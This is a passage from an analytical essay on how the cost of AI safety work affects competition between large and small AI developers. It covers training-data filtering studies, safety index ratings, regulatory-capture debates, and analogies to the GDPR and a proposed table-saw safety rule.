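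*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that customers can also weaken a hosted model's safety training if the supplier lets them retrain it on their own data. The supplier can still monitor the retrained model because it runs on the supplier's servers.

### Filtering the training data

Open-weight developers need protection that stays in the model after someone downloads it. Safety training stays in the model, but further training can undo it. Casper and colleagues report that the most durable methods have withstood only several hundred steps of deliberate retraining when outsiders tested them. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it.

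O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know little about subjects related to biological weapons. A simple program first searched every document for terms on a list and flagged fewer than 10% of the documents. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and select which ones to keep. The strictest version skipped this review and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

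The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. It took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $8,600 at an assumed $3 an hour. If the cost grew in proportion to the data, filtering 15 trillion tokens would cost about $240,000. That is about 0.5% of annual sales for the $50m entrant, which could reuse the filtered data for later models.

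The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biology text related to the threat, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best post-training methods could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is still not much training. They expect gathering suitable text to be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

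Filtering has other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The method appears to work for specialized knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which requires no precise knowledge. The models in the study were also small and deliberately uncompetitive, and most of the evidence about what they knew came from multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues add that a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the filter seem to matter a lot.

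In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases, rather than whole documents, from training data. This preserves more of the useful text around them. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

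Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered the data, then periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They measured how much retraining a model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical text:

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone (million tokens) | Filtering plus suppression (million tokens) | Ratio |
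|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20 |

Two million tokens is very little text, but the ratio rises steeply with model size. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering worked better in larger models. If this continues at commercial scale, which neither study tested, firms that train larger models will get more protection from the same published method.

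In the third study, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance* and concluded that their apparent resistance to retraining may not come from the filtering. They tested a limited amount of retraining, and they do not dispute that the filtered models know less about the subject when released. But developers can no longer rely on the 2025 figures to estimate how long the protection would last.

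Whether a firm can use the method also depends on timing. A firm that builds on a downloaded model is too late to filter the training data, because the original developer has already chosen it. A firm that trains its own model can filter the data, but it may not find out until the end of a long training run that the filter failed. An incumbent can correct the mistake in its next model, while an entrant may have money for only one attempt.

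### Ratings of developers' practice

Casper and colleagues checked what developers had reported about the most downloaded open-weight model from each of ten organizations, as of October 2025. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing how its model behaved after harmful retraining, and none mentioned training a model to resist it. A developer may do more than it reports, so the true numbers may be higher.

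Size only partly explains which developers mentioned selecting data. Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI all did, while two smaller Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, did not. LG's research arm did not either, though it belongs to a large industrial group. In a separate check of image and video models, the small firm Black Forest Labs mentioned it, but the large Chinese technology company Tencent did not.

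The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of practices. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The institute then averaged the experts' grades, counting the top grade, A+, as 4.3 points.

| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
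|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | C− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not rated | F | F |

The top three are all incumbents, but wealthier companies do not always rank higher. Anthropic is ahead of Google, and Z.ai is level with Alibaba, a far larger company.

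The index partly measures openness. Eighteen of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, so a small firm that worked carefully but published little would score badly. The institute wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. Redwood's warning applies to this kind of pressure, because a company could raise its grade by publishing better documents without changing its models. The index also only covers evidence up to June 3, before OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models later in the year.

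Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and it resisted hijacking attempts better than other open-weight models. CAISI tested the American models with their hosted safeguards switched on but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, so part of the difference may come from how the model was released rather than how much care Z.ai took.

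Other Chinese developers did worse or no better. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had earlier placed DeepSeek behind American developers on security. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

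### What firms cannot afford and what they do not choose

Some safety work clearly costs more than a small firm can afford, such as training a tester like GPT-Red or moving 150 engineers to security work.

Many of the gaps in the ratings have little to do with price. The Future of Life Institute lists improvements each company could make with "relatively modest effort". It asks Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba to publish a full safety framework, which takes mainly staff time. The panel also criticizes Mistral's leaders for playing down the most serious risks, and a cheaper classifier would not change that view. Incumbents also leave inexpensive measures undone. The institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group, which would cost almost nothing.

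Meta is the clearest case of a rich firm with weak practice. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta received some of the worst grades in the December 2025 index, although it is one of the most valuable companies in the world. Seven months later it rose from sixth to fourth, and the panel credited it with a more detailed safety framework. Meta could have paid for that framework at any time. xAI, which is also rich, fell from fourth to seventh, and the panel found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

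Some small organizations also have strong safety practices. The non-profit EleutherAI led the training and filtering for *Deep Ignorance* with the UK AI Security Institute, and built its filters on processors donated by the cloud company CoreWeave. Glarou and Jaggi, two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, trained their largest model on five processors. These research projects were not under commercial pressure to ship a product, but they show that the methods do not require a large developer's budget.

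Z.ai is in between. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105m and its July 2026 market value at $65bn. If safety cost it $10m a year plus 5% of revenue, as in the invented example, it would spend about 14.5% of its revenue on safety, just under the example's 15% limit. It could also raise $65m, enough to cover the fixed cost for more than six years, by selling new shares worth 0.1% of the company. A firm that investors value this highly can afford more than its revenue alone suggests.

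Outsiders cannot always tell whether a firm that does not use a free safety tool is unable or unwilling to use it. A firm with two safety engineers, for example, may ignore the tool because neither has time to learn it. Comparing firms with similar means, or one firm over time, gives some indication. Meta's improvement and xAI's decline are hard to explain by cost.

Open-weight developers in particular have weak commercial reasons to adopt safety techniques. Casper and colleagues note that private firms currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for these models. A company that builds a tutoring app gains nothing from a model that knows less about dangerous biology, so it will not pay more for one. Most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be harmed by misuse, who are not the developer's customers. Apart from any legal duties, the decision to add safeguards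 depends largely on what the developer's leaders believe.

Standards vary accordingly among these developers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common rule for when a model is safe enough to release openly, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta had released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

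Practice can also change without a fall in price. Gomes cites a figure that the number of companies publishing frameworks for the most serious AI risks more than doubled during 2025, though these documents had never cost much to write. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Cost mattered here because a pause is expensive when competitors continue, but cheaper safeguards would do little to reduce that expense.

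### When the price falls but safety does not improve

In the original invented example, halving the fixed cost of safety narrowed the gap between the entrant and the incumbent from 19.9 to 9.95 percentage points of revenue. That calculation compares what the two firms would pay if both did the same work. If the entrant skips the work behind the fixed cost, it spends 5% of its revenue on safety before and after the change, a slightly smaller share than the incumbent spends. Cheaper techniques then halve the calculated gap without changing the entrant's spending or the safety of its models.

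Redwood's two routes to safety can be put into numbers. Suppose that each 1% of revenue spent on safety halves the remaining risk, and that a better technique then lets each 1% cut the risk to a quarter. All three firms below keep their spending the same:

| Firm | Share of revenue spent on safety | Remaining risk before | Remaining risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 4% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
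| Willing entrant | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| Unwilling entrant | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The willing entrant benefits a great deal. The gap between its risk and the incumbent's shrinks in percentage points, although the ratio of the two risks rises from 8 to 64. The unwilling entrant falls further behind by both measures. The incumbent might instead keep its risk at 6.25% and halve its spending to 2% of revenue, in which case the better technique would save it money without reducing its risk.

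If the unwilling entrant began spending 1% of its revenue on safety, it would halve its risk even with the old technique. While it spends nothing, a better technique can't help it unless safety measures are already built into a model it rents or downloads.

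## What happens when the required level of safety rises

A developer that would prefer to spend nothing on safety may still have to, because business customers can refuse to buy from it, courts can make it pay for harm, and lawmakers can set conditions on what it sells. All three are likely to require more as safety gets cheaper, since a precaution that seems excessive at $10m a year may seem like basic care at $1m. Firms then spend some of what a better technique saves them on meeting the higher standard, and they can end up spending as much as before, or more.

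### From cheaper techniques to higher standards

Negligence law offers a simple version of this. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from a pier, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a safety test costs $3m a year and would prevent harm worth $2m a year on average. Under Hand's formula, a developer can skip the test without being negligent. If researchers then cut the cost to $1m, skipping it becomes negligent, although the risk is the same as before. Courts rarely have real numbers for the formula, but many compare burden and risk this way.

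Hand's formula requires less of small firms. If harm grows in proportion to use, an entrant with a two-hundredth of the incumbent's traffic causes $10,000 of expected harm where the incumbent causes $2m, so the formula requires only the incumbent to run the $1m test. A customer's checklist or a statute applies equally to both firms unless it explicitly makes an allowance for small ones.

When everyone has to meet the same standard, a firm's fixed safety cost is the price of a unit of safety work, *c*, times the amount of work the standard requires, *q*. The cost-share gap becomes

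$$\text{gap} = c\,q\left(\frac{1}{R_{\text{entrant}}} - \frac{1}{R_{\text{incumbent}}}\right)$$

A better technique lowers *c*. If the required work *q* grows just enough to offset this, the gap stays the same, and if *q* grows more than that, the gap widens. The table applies this to the invented firms with revenues of $50m and $10bn, each of which started with a fixed cost of $10m and per-use costs of 5% of revenue.

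| Change | Incumbent's share | Entrant's share | Gap in points | Break-even revenue for a new firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.1% | 25% | 19.9 | $100m |
| Price of safety work halves | 5.05% | 15% | 9.95 | $50m |
| Price halves, all firms must do twice the work | 5.1% | 25% | 19.9 | $100m |
| Price halves, all firms must do four times the work | 5.2% | 45% | 39.8 | $200m |
| Price halves, only firms with revenue above $500m must do four times the work | 5.2% | 15% | 9.8 | $50m |

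If each test costs half as much but all firms must do four times the work, the entrant is much worse off than before the technique existed, while the incumbent is barely affected.

Leading firms' practices can influence the required level of safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets frontier developers design their own methods of managing risk and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. If lawmakers learn what is feasible mainly from the richest developers, later rules could require every developer to do what the richest can afford.

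### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent may welcome a stricter rule that it also has to obey, because it can gain if the rule burdens its competitors more heavily. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The term comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), which compares the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs is more attractive because the firm doesn't need to lose money first and its rivals don't have to leave the market. They produce less as soon as their costs rise, which lets the dominant firm charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that benefits.

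They also worked out when the strategy pays. For a dominant firm facing many small rivals, it is enough that

$$\frac{\Delta MC_{\text{rivals}}}{1 + \dfrac{1}{1-\sigma}\cdot\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_s}} > \Delta AC_{\text{dominant}}$$

The right side is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The left side is the price increase the firm can charge without losing sales. This price increase depends on how much the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) rises, on the dominant firm's market share *σ*, and on how strongly customers' demand (*ε*) and rivals' output (*ε<sub>s</sub>*) respond to price. With a market share of 60%, *ε* of 1 and *ε<sub>s</sub>* of 2, the denominator is 2.25. A rule that adds $1 to the rivals' marginal cost then lets the dominant firm raise its price by about 44 cents, and the firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than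 44 cents.

A law might require every developer to run strong classifiers on all traffic. In the earlier example, the older classifier design cost 7.1% of a developer's revenue and the newer one about 0.2%. If only the incumbent has the newer design, it can raise prices by about 3.2% under the law to cover a cost of 0.2%. If everyone has the newer design, prices rise by less than 0.1%, which doesn't cover the incumbent's cost. A firm with a secret, cheap technique therefore has a commercial reason to lobby for a mandate, and publishing the technique removes most of that reason.

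A fixed cost, such as a compulsory $10m audit, doesn't change what a rival spends to answer one more query, so it doesn't raise prices in this way. But Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough increase in average costs can drive some small firms out and deter others from entering. Compulsory tests, audits and reports are therefore more likely to protect an incumbent by keeping competitors out than by making their queries more expensive.

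The condition does not concern motives. An incumbent can profit from a rule it sincerely believes in, and the rule can still prevent more harm than it costs.

### When incumbents face stricter demands

Incumbents may also have to meet a higher standard than entrants. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) assume this in their model in *Safety vs. Performance*. They reason that regulations often place heavier duties on companies that use the most computing power to train AI models, and that the public is more likely to discover failures in a product with many users. In the model, a company suffers reputational damage if its safety violations exceed a limit, and the incumbent's limit is stricter.

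The model replaces the language model with linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. One set of weights gives the most useful outputs and another gives the safest. Each company decides what share of its training data to label with useful outputs and labels the rest with safe ones. Labeling more of the data with safe outputs makes its product safer but less useful. All users choose the more useful product, so the entry threshold, *N<sub>E</sub>*\*, is the smallest number of training examples the entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance.

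Theorem 1 covers the simplest case, in which the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant faces no safety limit at all:

$$N_E^* \asymp \frac{1}{\bigl(\sqrt{L^*} - \sqrt{\min(L^*,\, \tau_I)}\bigr)^{2/\nu}}$$

*L*\* measures the conflict between safety and performance as the average squared difference between the safest outputs and the most useful ones. It shrinks as *ρ*, the correlation between the two objectives, rises. The incumbent's limit, *τ<sub>I</sub>*, is the largest safety violation it can tolerate, so a lower value means a stricter standard. The formula uses "min" because a limit above *L*\* has no effect. The exponent *ν* describes how quickly more data reduces the entrant's error. The sign ≍ means the two sides match up to a constant factor, so the formula can compare two situations but can't give the number of examples needed.

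The theorem's formula comes from setting the incumbent's performance loss equal to the entrant's. With unlimited data, an incumbent that uses a share *u* of useful labels has a safety violation of *u*²*L*\* and a performance loss of (1 − *u*)²*L*\*. It raises *u* until the violation reaches *τ<sub>I</sub>*, where its performance loss equals the square of the expression in the formula's brackets. The entrant trains for usefulness alone, and its loss falls in proportion to *N*<sup>−*ν*</sup>.

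Jagadeesan and colleagues take 0.34 as a realistic value of *ν* for language models. Suppose the incumbent's limit is 0.49 and the conflict is 1. The expression in the brackets is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the conflict falls to 0.81, the expression falls to 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the data an entrant needs rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.2}\right)^{2/0.34} \approx 10.9$$

| Conflict *L*\* | Incumbent's limit *τ<sub>I</sub>* | Incumbent's performance loss | Data the entrant needs (first row = 1) |
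|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.04 | about 11 |
| 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.01 | about 640 |
| 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 1 |

The entrant had benefited from the performance the incumbent lost by being safe. When the incumbent loses less, its product improves and the entrant needs more data to compete. The entrant's own product doesn't improve, because it was not trying to be safe. If the conflict between safety and performance fell to 0.49, the incumbent would meet its limit without losing any performance, and no amount of data would let the entrant catch up.

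In the last row of the table, the public responds to the weaker conflict by tightening the incumbent's limit from 0.49 to 0.36. The incumbent's performance loss returns to 0.09, and the entry threshold returns to its original level. Raising the standard only for incumbents can therefore cancel the advantage they get from a better technique.

Treating a weaker conflict as "cheaper safety" is an interpretation, because the model doesn't include prices, salaries or computing bills. *L*\* most closely matches the performance loss in the alignment tax. A training method that makes an AI model safer without making it less helpful would lower *L*\*, but free testing software or a classifier that does the same job with less computing would not. The 11-fold increase is therefore not evidence about most of the savings described in earlier sections.

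The model is also highly simplified. Real incumbents have limited data, and Jagadeesan and colleagues found that this changes the result. When the incumbent has little data, an entrant needs about as much as the incumbent does, and its looser safety limit doesn't help. In a middle range, the amount the entrant needs grows as the incumbent's data to the power 0.75, so if the incumbent collects 16 times as much data, the entrant needs only 8 times as much. Beyond that range, the amount the entrant needs stops growing. The model also leaves out users who want different things from a product, firms that build on other companies' models, and whether a firm can survive after it enters the market.

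The assumption that entrants face looser demands doesn't always hold either. A hospital choosing a supplier may ask a start-up for the same assurances it would ask of a famous company, or for more, because it knows less about the start-up.

Entry quickly gets harder as the two firms' safety limits converge. In Theorem 5, the entrant has its own safety limit, and *D* measures its remaining advantage as the difference between the performance losses the two firms would have with unlimited data. As *D* shrinks, the data the entrant needs grows as *D* to the power −2.94 while *D* is large, then as *D* to the power −3.94, and possibly faster when *D* is very small. Halving *D* multiplies the requirement by about 8 at first and about 15 later. When the limits are equal, *D* is zero and the entrant can't match an incumbent that has unlimited data.

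A technique that becomes cheap enough for customers to expect it from every developer could cause this kind of convergence. The entrant would lose its looser standard but would also have lower costs. Jagadeesan and colleagues account for only the first effect, and the cost-share gap reflects only the second, so neither alone is enough to determine which effect is larger.

### Website vendors after the EU's data protection law

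The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides better evidence on what happens when a standard rises for firms of all sizes at once. It became enforceable on May 25, 2018, and limits how firms handle personal data, with fines of up to 4% of a firm's global revenue. The regulation affected websites partly through their vendors, the outside companies that supply advertising, visitor statistics and other services, because many vendors collect data about visitors.

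In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly checked during 2018 which vendors more than 27,000 websites used, connecting as if from France. They measured concentration by summing the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

| | Before the deadline | One week after | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | almost none |
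| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | +0.6% |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | −6.3% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | +6.3% |

Websites cut small vendors more than large ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large vendors because these vendors have better products or because they seem more likely to comply with the law, which lowers the website's own legal risk. They found that concentration did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, so the change was driven by the websites' choices rather than the visitors'.

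For AI, the case suggests that a rule can hurt small suppliers through their customers, even if the suppliers could afford to comply. A bank that is liable for the behavior of the model it rents may choose a well-known developer as a precaution. Cheaper techniques would then help a small developer only if it could prove to the bank that it used them.

The effect on the whole market lasted only months, but it is hard to say why. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have relaxed as a result. The number of vendors per site had also been growing before the law, which could have hidden a lasting effect. Cheaper compliance does not seem to be the main explanation. Use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled, from a very low level, but websites' adoption of privacy tools accounted for less than 2% of the rebound. In advertising, which regulators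 watched most closely, part of the increase in concentration remained. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether the large vendors used their stronger position to charge more.

### A patented brake and a proposed mandate

Table saws injure tens of thousands of Americans a year. SawStop sells saws that stop the blade almost immediately when it touches skin. In 2003, its founder Stephen Gass and others connected with the company asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require systems to reduce such injuries. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), a US appeals court upheld a jury's award to a man who had hurt his hand on a saw without this kind of protection.

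The agency eventually proposed a rule, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (Federal Register, 2023), that would have required every saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 mm into a test probe approaching the blade at one metre per second. The agency estimated that injuries cost society about $3,500 over the life of a typical small saw, while the rule would cost $338 to $1,210 per saw. It put the net benefit for all saws at $1.28bn to $2.32bn a year. By Hand's reasoning, the precaution was clearly worth requiring.

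But complying with the rule would have been much cheaper for SawStop than for its competitors. CPSC (2023) counted 23 firms selling table saws in the United States, seven of them small. The extra parts would cost $58 to $74 per saw, but redesigning each model would cost about $100,000 to $700,000. At the higher figure, a firm that sold 70,000 saws of one model would pay $10 per saw, and a firm that sold 1,000 would pay $700. The cheapest saws would more than double in price, to $400 or more. SawStop's cheapest saw already had the brake and cost $900, so the rule would have removed its low-priced competition without requiring it to change anything.

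Competitors also needed the legal right to use such a system. Bosch sold a rival saw until January 2017, when the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing it because it infringed two SawStop patents. CPSC expected most small manufacturers to license a system and pay royalties to a competitor. It thought they would probably leave the market if they couldn't get a licence on acceptable terms.

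Accused of creating a monopoly, the agency pointed out that the rule set a level of performance and let firms choose how to reach it. It also planned to give them three years to comply. The Austrian firm Felder already offered an alternative, but only on a saw that cost more than $25,000, so it was of little immediate use to a company selling saws for $150. In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder for patent infringement. Two of the agency's commissioners took the lawsuit as evidence that SawStop intended to act as a "gatekeeper" (Feldman and Dziak, 2024, *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*).

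SawStop had tried to answer this objection. Industry Today quotes its chief executive, Matt Howard, as saying that the company would give a key patent to the public on the day a rule covering all table saws took effect. The offer would have lowered one barrier for competitors, but only once the mandate applied to them, and it would not have reduced the cost of redesigning their saws.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, called for the proposal to be withdrawn, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. The CPSC withdrew it on September 29 (Federal Register, 2025). Feldman, by then the agency's chairman, had said that rules which restrict competition without reasonably advancing safety were no longer a priority, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning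 Point”*. The CPSC had earlier estimated that this rule would prevent or reduce the severity of about 49,000 injuries a year. Concern about one firm's patents helped stop a rule whose estimated benefits were several times its costs.

AI developers are in a somewhat better position than saw makers, because patents are probably a weaker barrier for safety methods than for saw brakes, and software needs no new factory tooling. But developers still have to fit a published technique to each new model, which is much like redesigning a saw to fit a brake. A regulator that counted only what Anthropic spends to run a classifier would miss the cost of that work, just as one that counted only the $58 in parts would miss the cost of redesigning the saw.

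### The 2026 dispute over frontier AI rules

Critics now make a similar charge against the large AI companies. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

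Others object to the timing or to the idea of slowing down. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fears that a slowdown could consolidate the leading labs' power while many other firms are trying to catch up.

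The labs have long replied that they want the rules to apply to themselves. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that regulation should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead without slowing down smaller companies. When Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, Dario Amodei answered that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500m. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

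Amodei's point about customers is convincing for start-ups that use Anthropic's models, but much less so for those that train their own and compete with Anthropic. The rules themselves have to protect these competitors.

SB 53 applies its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have yearly revenue above $500m. The revenue test limits the share of revenue that a fixed cost can take from a covered firm. If those duties cost $10m a year, they would take less than 2% of any covered firm's revenue. They would take 20% of the $50m entrant's revenue if the law applied to everyone. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, exempting the entrant also keeps its safety requirement looser than the incumbent's, which makes entry easier.

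A threshold based only on computing power protects entrants less well, and its protection weakens each year. If each processor performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 7 million processor-hours, or roughly $21m at an assumed $3 an hour. Many well-funded start-ups with little revenue could pay that today. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $5m in four years. Sacks's warning that the bill would "eventually" reach far more companies is therefore plausible if the bill has no revenue test and nobody updates the computing threshold. Adding a revenue test would meet most of his objection without weakening the duties on the largest labs.

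The criticism about Chinese competitors applies to some rules more than others. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below California's $500m threshold, so a law with a similar threshold would not burden it much. A rule based on training compute, or one that restricted open-weight releases as such, could burden it heavily and would give American labs more to gain.

A slowdown's effect on competition depends on who stops. The voluntary delays of 2026 burdened the developers that delayed rather than their rivals, but a compulsory freeze on all training above a certain size would let the leaders keep their existing models while preventing challengers from building better ones.

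A well-drawn threshold can exempt small developers from a law, but customers can still ask them for everything the law requires of large ones, much as websites turned to Google when the GDPR took effect. Ziosi and her colleagues list which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make as it implements SB 53.

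## Whether a smaller gap makes AI safer

Exempting small developers from a safety rule, or giving them a cheap way to meet it, helps them compete with large ones but does not necessarily make a disaster less likely. The same technique can increase both competition and the risk of disaster, or reduce both.

Narrowing the gap and making AI safer are mostly compatible goals for everyday failures, because customers notice when a chatbot makes mistakes and can switch to a better one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. But it reports signs that firms neglect catastrophic risks, such as leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people,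 delayed or hard to trace, which may explain this neglect. The dispute over whether a smaller gap makes AI safer is therefore mainly about severe harm.

### Close rivals and concentrated power

A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and if that competitor is only weeks behind, even a short delay could be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would encourage secrecy and take time and resources from safety research, and that those willing to abandon safety might reach superintelligence first. On this view, a technique that helps entrants catch up makes it harder for the leaders to be cautious.

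*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) went as far as preferring a monopoly run by a responsible developer to breakneck competition, because society would have more time to understand and regulate AI. This depends on the monopolist being responsible and staying so. In 2023, the evidence that the leading firms were responsible came mostly from their own statements, and the paper warned that investment from Microsoft and Google might lead them to give safety less priority.

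Others regard concentration as a danger in itself. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to a few companies deciding who may work on it. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. But airlines also have to meet common minimum standards, so aviation is weak evidence that broad participation is enough by itself.

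Concentration can also make failures larger. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) notes that if hospitals and banks rely on a handful of AI systems, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. Entrants could reduce this risk by training their own models, but those that rent the same model or install the same free classifier would do little to reduce it, even if they competed well on price.

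### Two developers in the Jensen model

The alignment-tax model of Jensen and colleagues can also show what competition does to safety. Each developer chooses how much computing power to buy, and a second formula gives the performance it gets from the part it does not spend on safety, *X<sub>p</sub>*:

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its safety, *s*, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so an *s* of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. In the main version of the model, either developer can cause a disaster that harms both, so two developers with an *s* of 9 have an 81% chance of avoiding one.

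If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by *c*, substituting the second formula into the first shows that its safety changes by a factor of

$$c^{\,\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

Let *α* and *β* both be 0.5. When *θ* is 1.5, doubling all computing multiplies safety by about 0.84, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. The chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 81% to 78%. When *θ* is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies safety by about 1.19, and the chance rises from 81% to 84%. Jensen and colleagues found that for identical developers, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example.

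A better safety technique can raise the productivity of safety work, *A*, or lower the tax, *θ*. Lowering *θ* from 1.5 to 0.5 would make falling computer prices beneficial instead of dangerous.

Raising *A* helps less than one might expect, because developers can move some of the computing power they save into performance. Suppose *α* and *β* are 0.5, *θ* is 1, a disaster costs each developer as much as winning is worth, and each starts with an *s* of 9. Solving the model for a technique that doubles *A* gives these results:

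| Who has the technique | Chance of no disaster | Adopter's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer | 81% | – |
| Both, with computing budgets unchanged | 90% | 50% |
| Both, after they adjust their budgets | 86% | 50% |
| One only, after both adjust | 83.5% | 54% |

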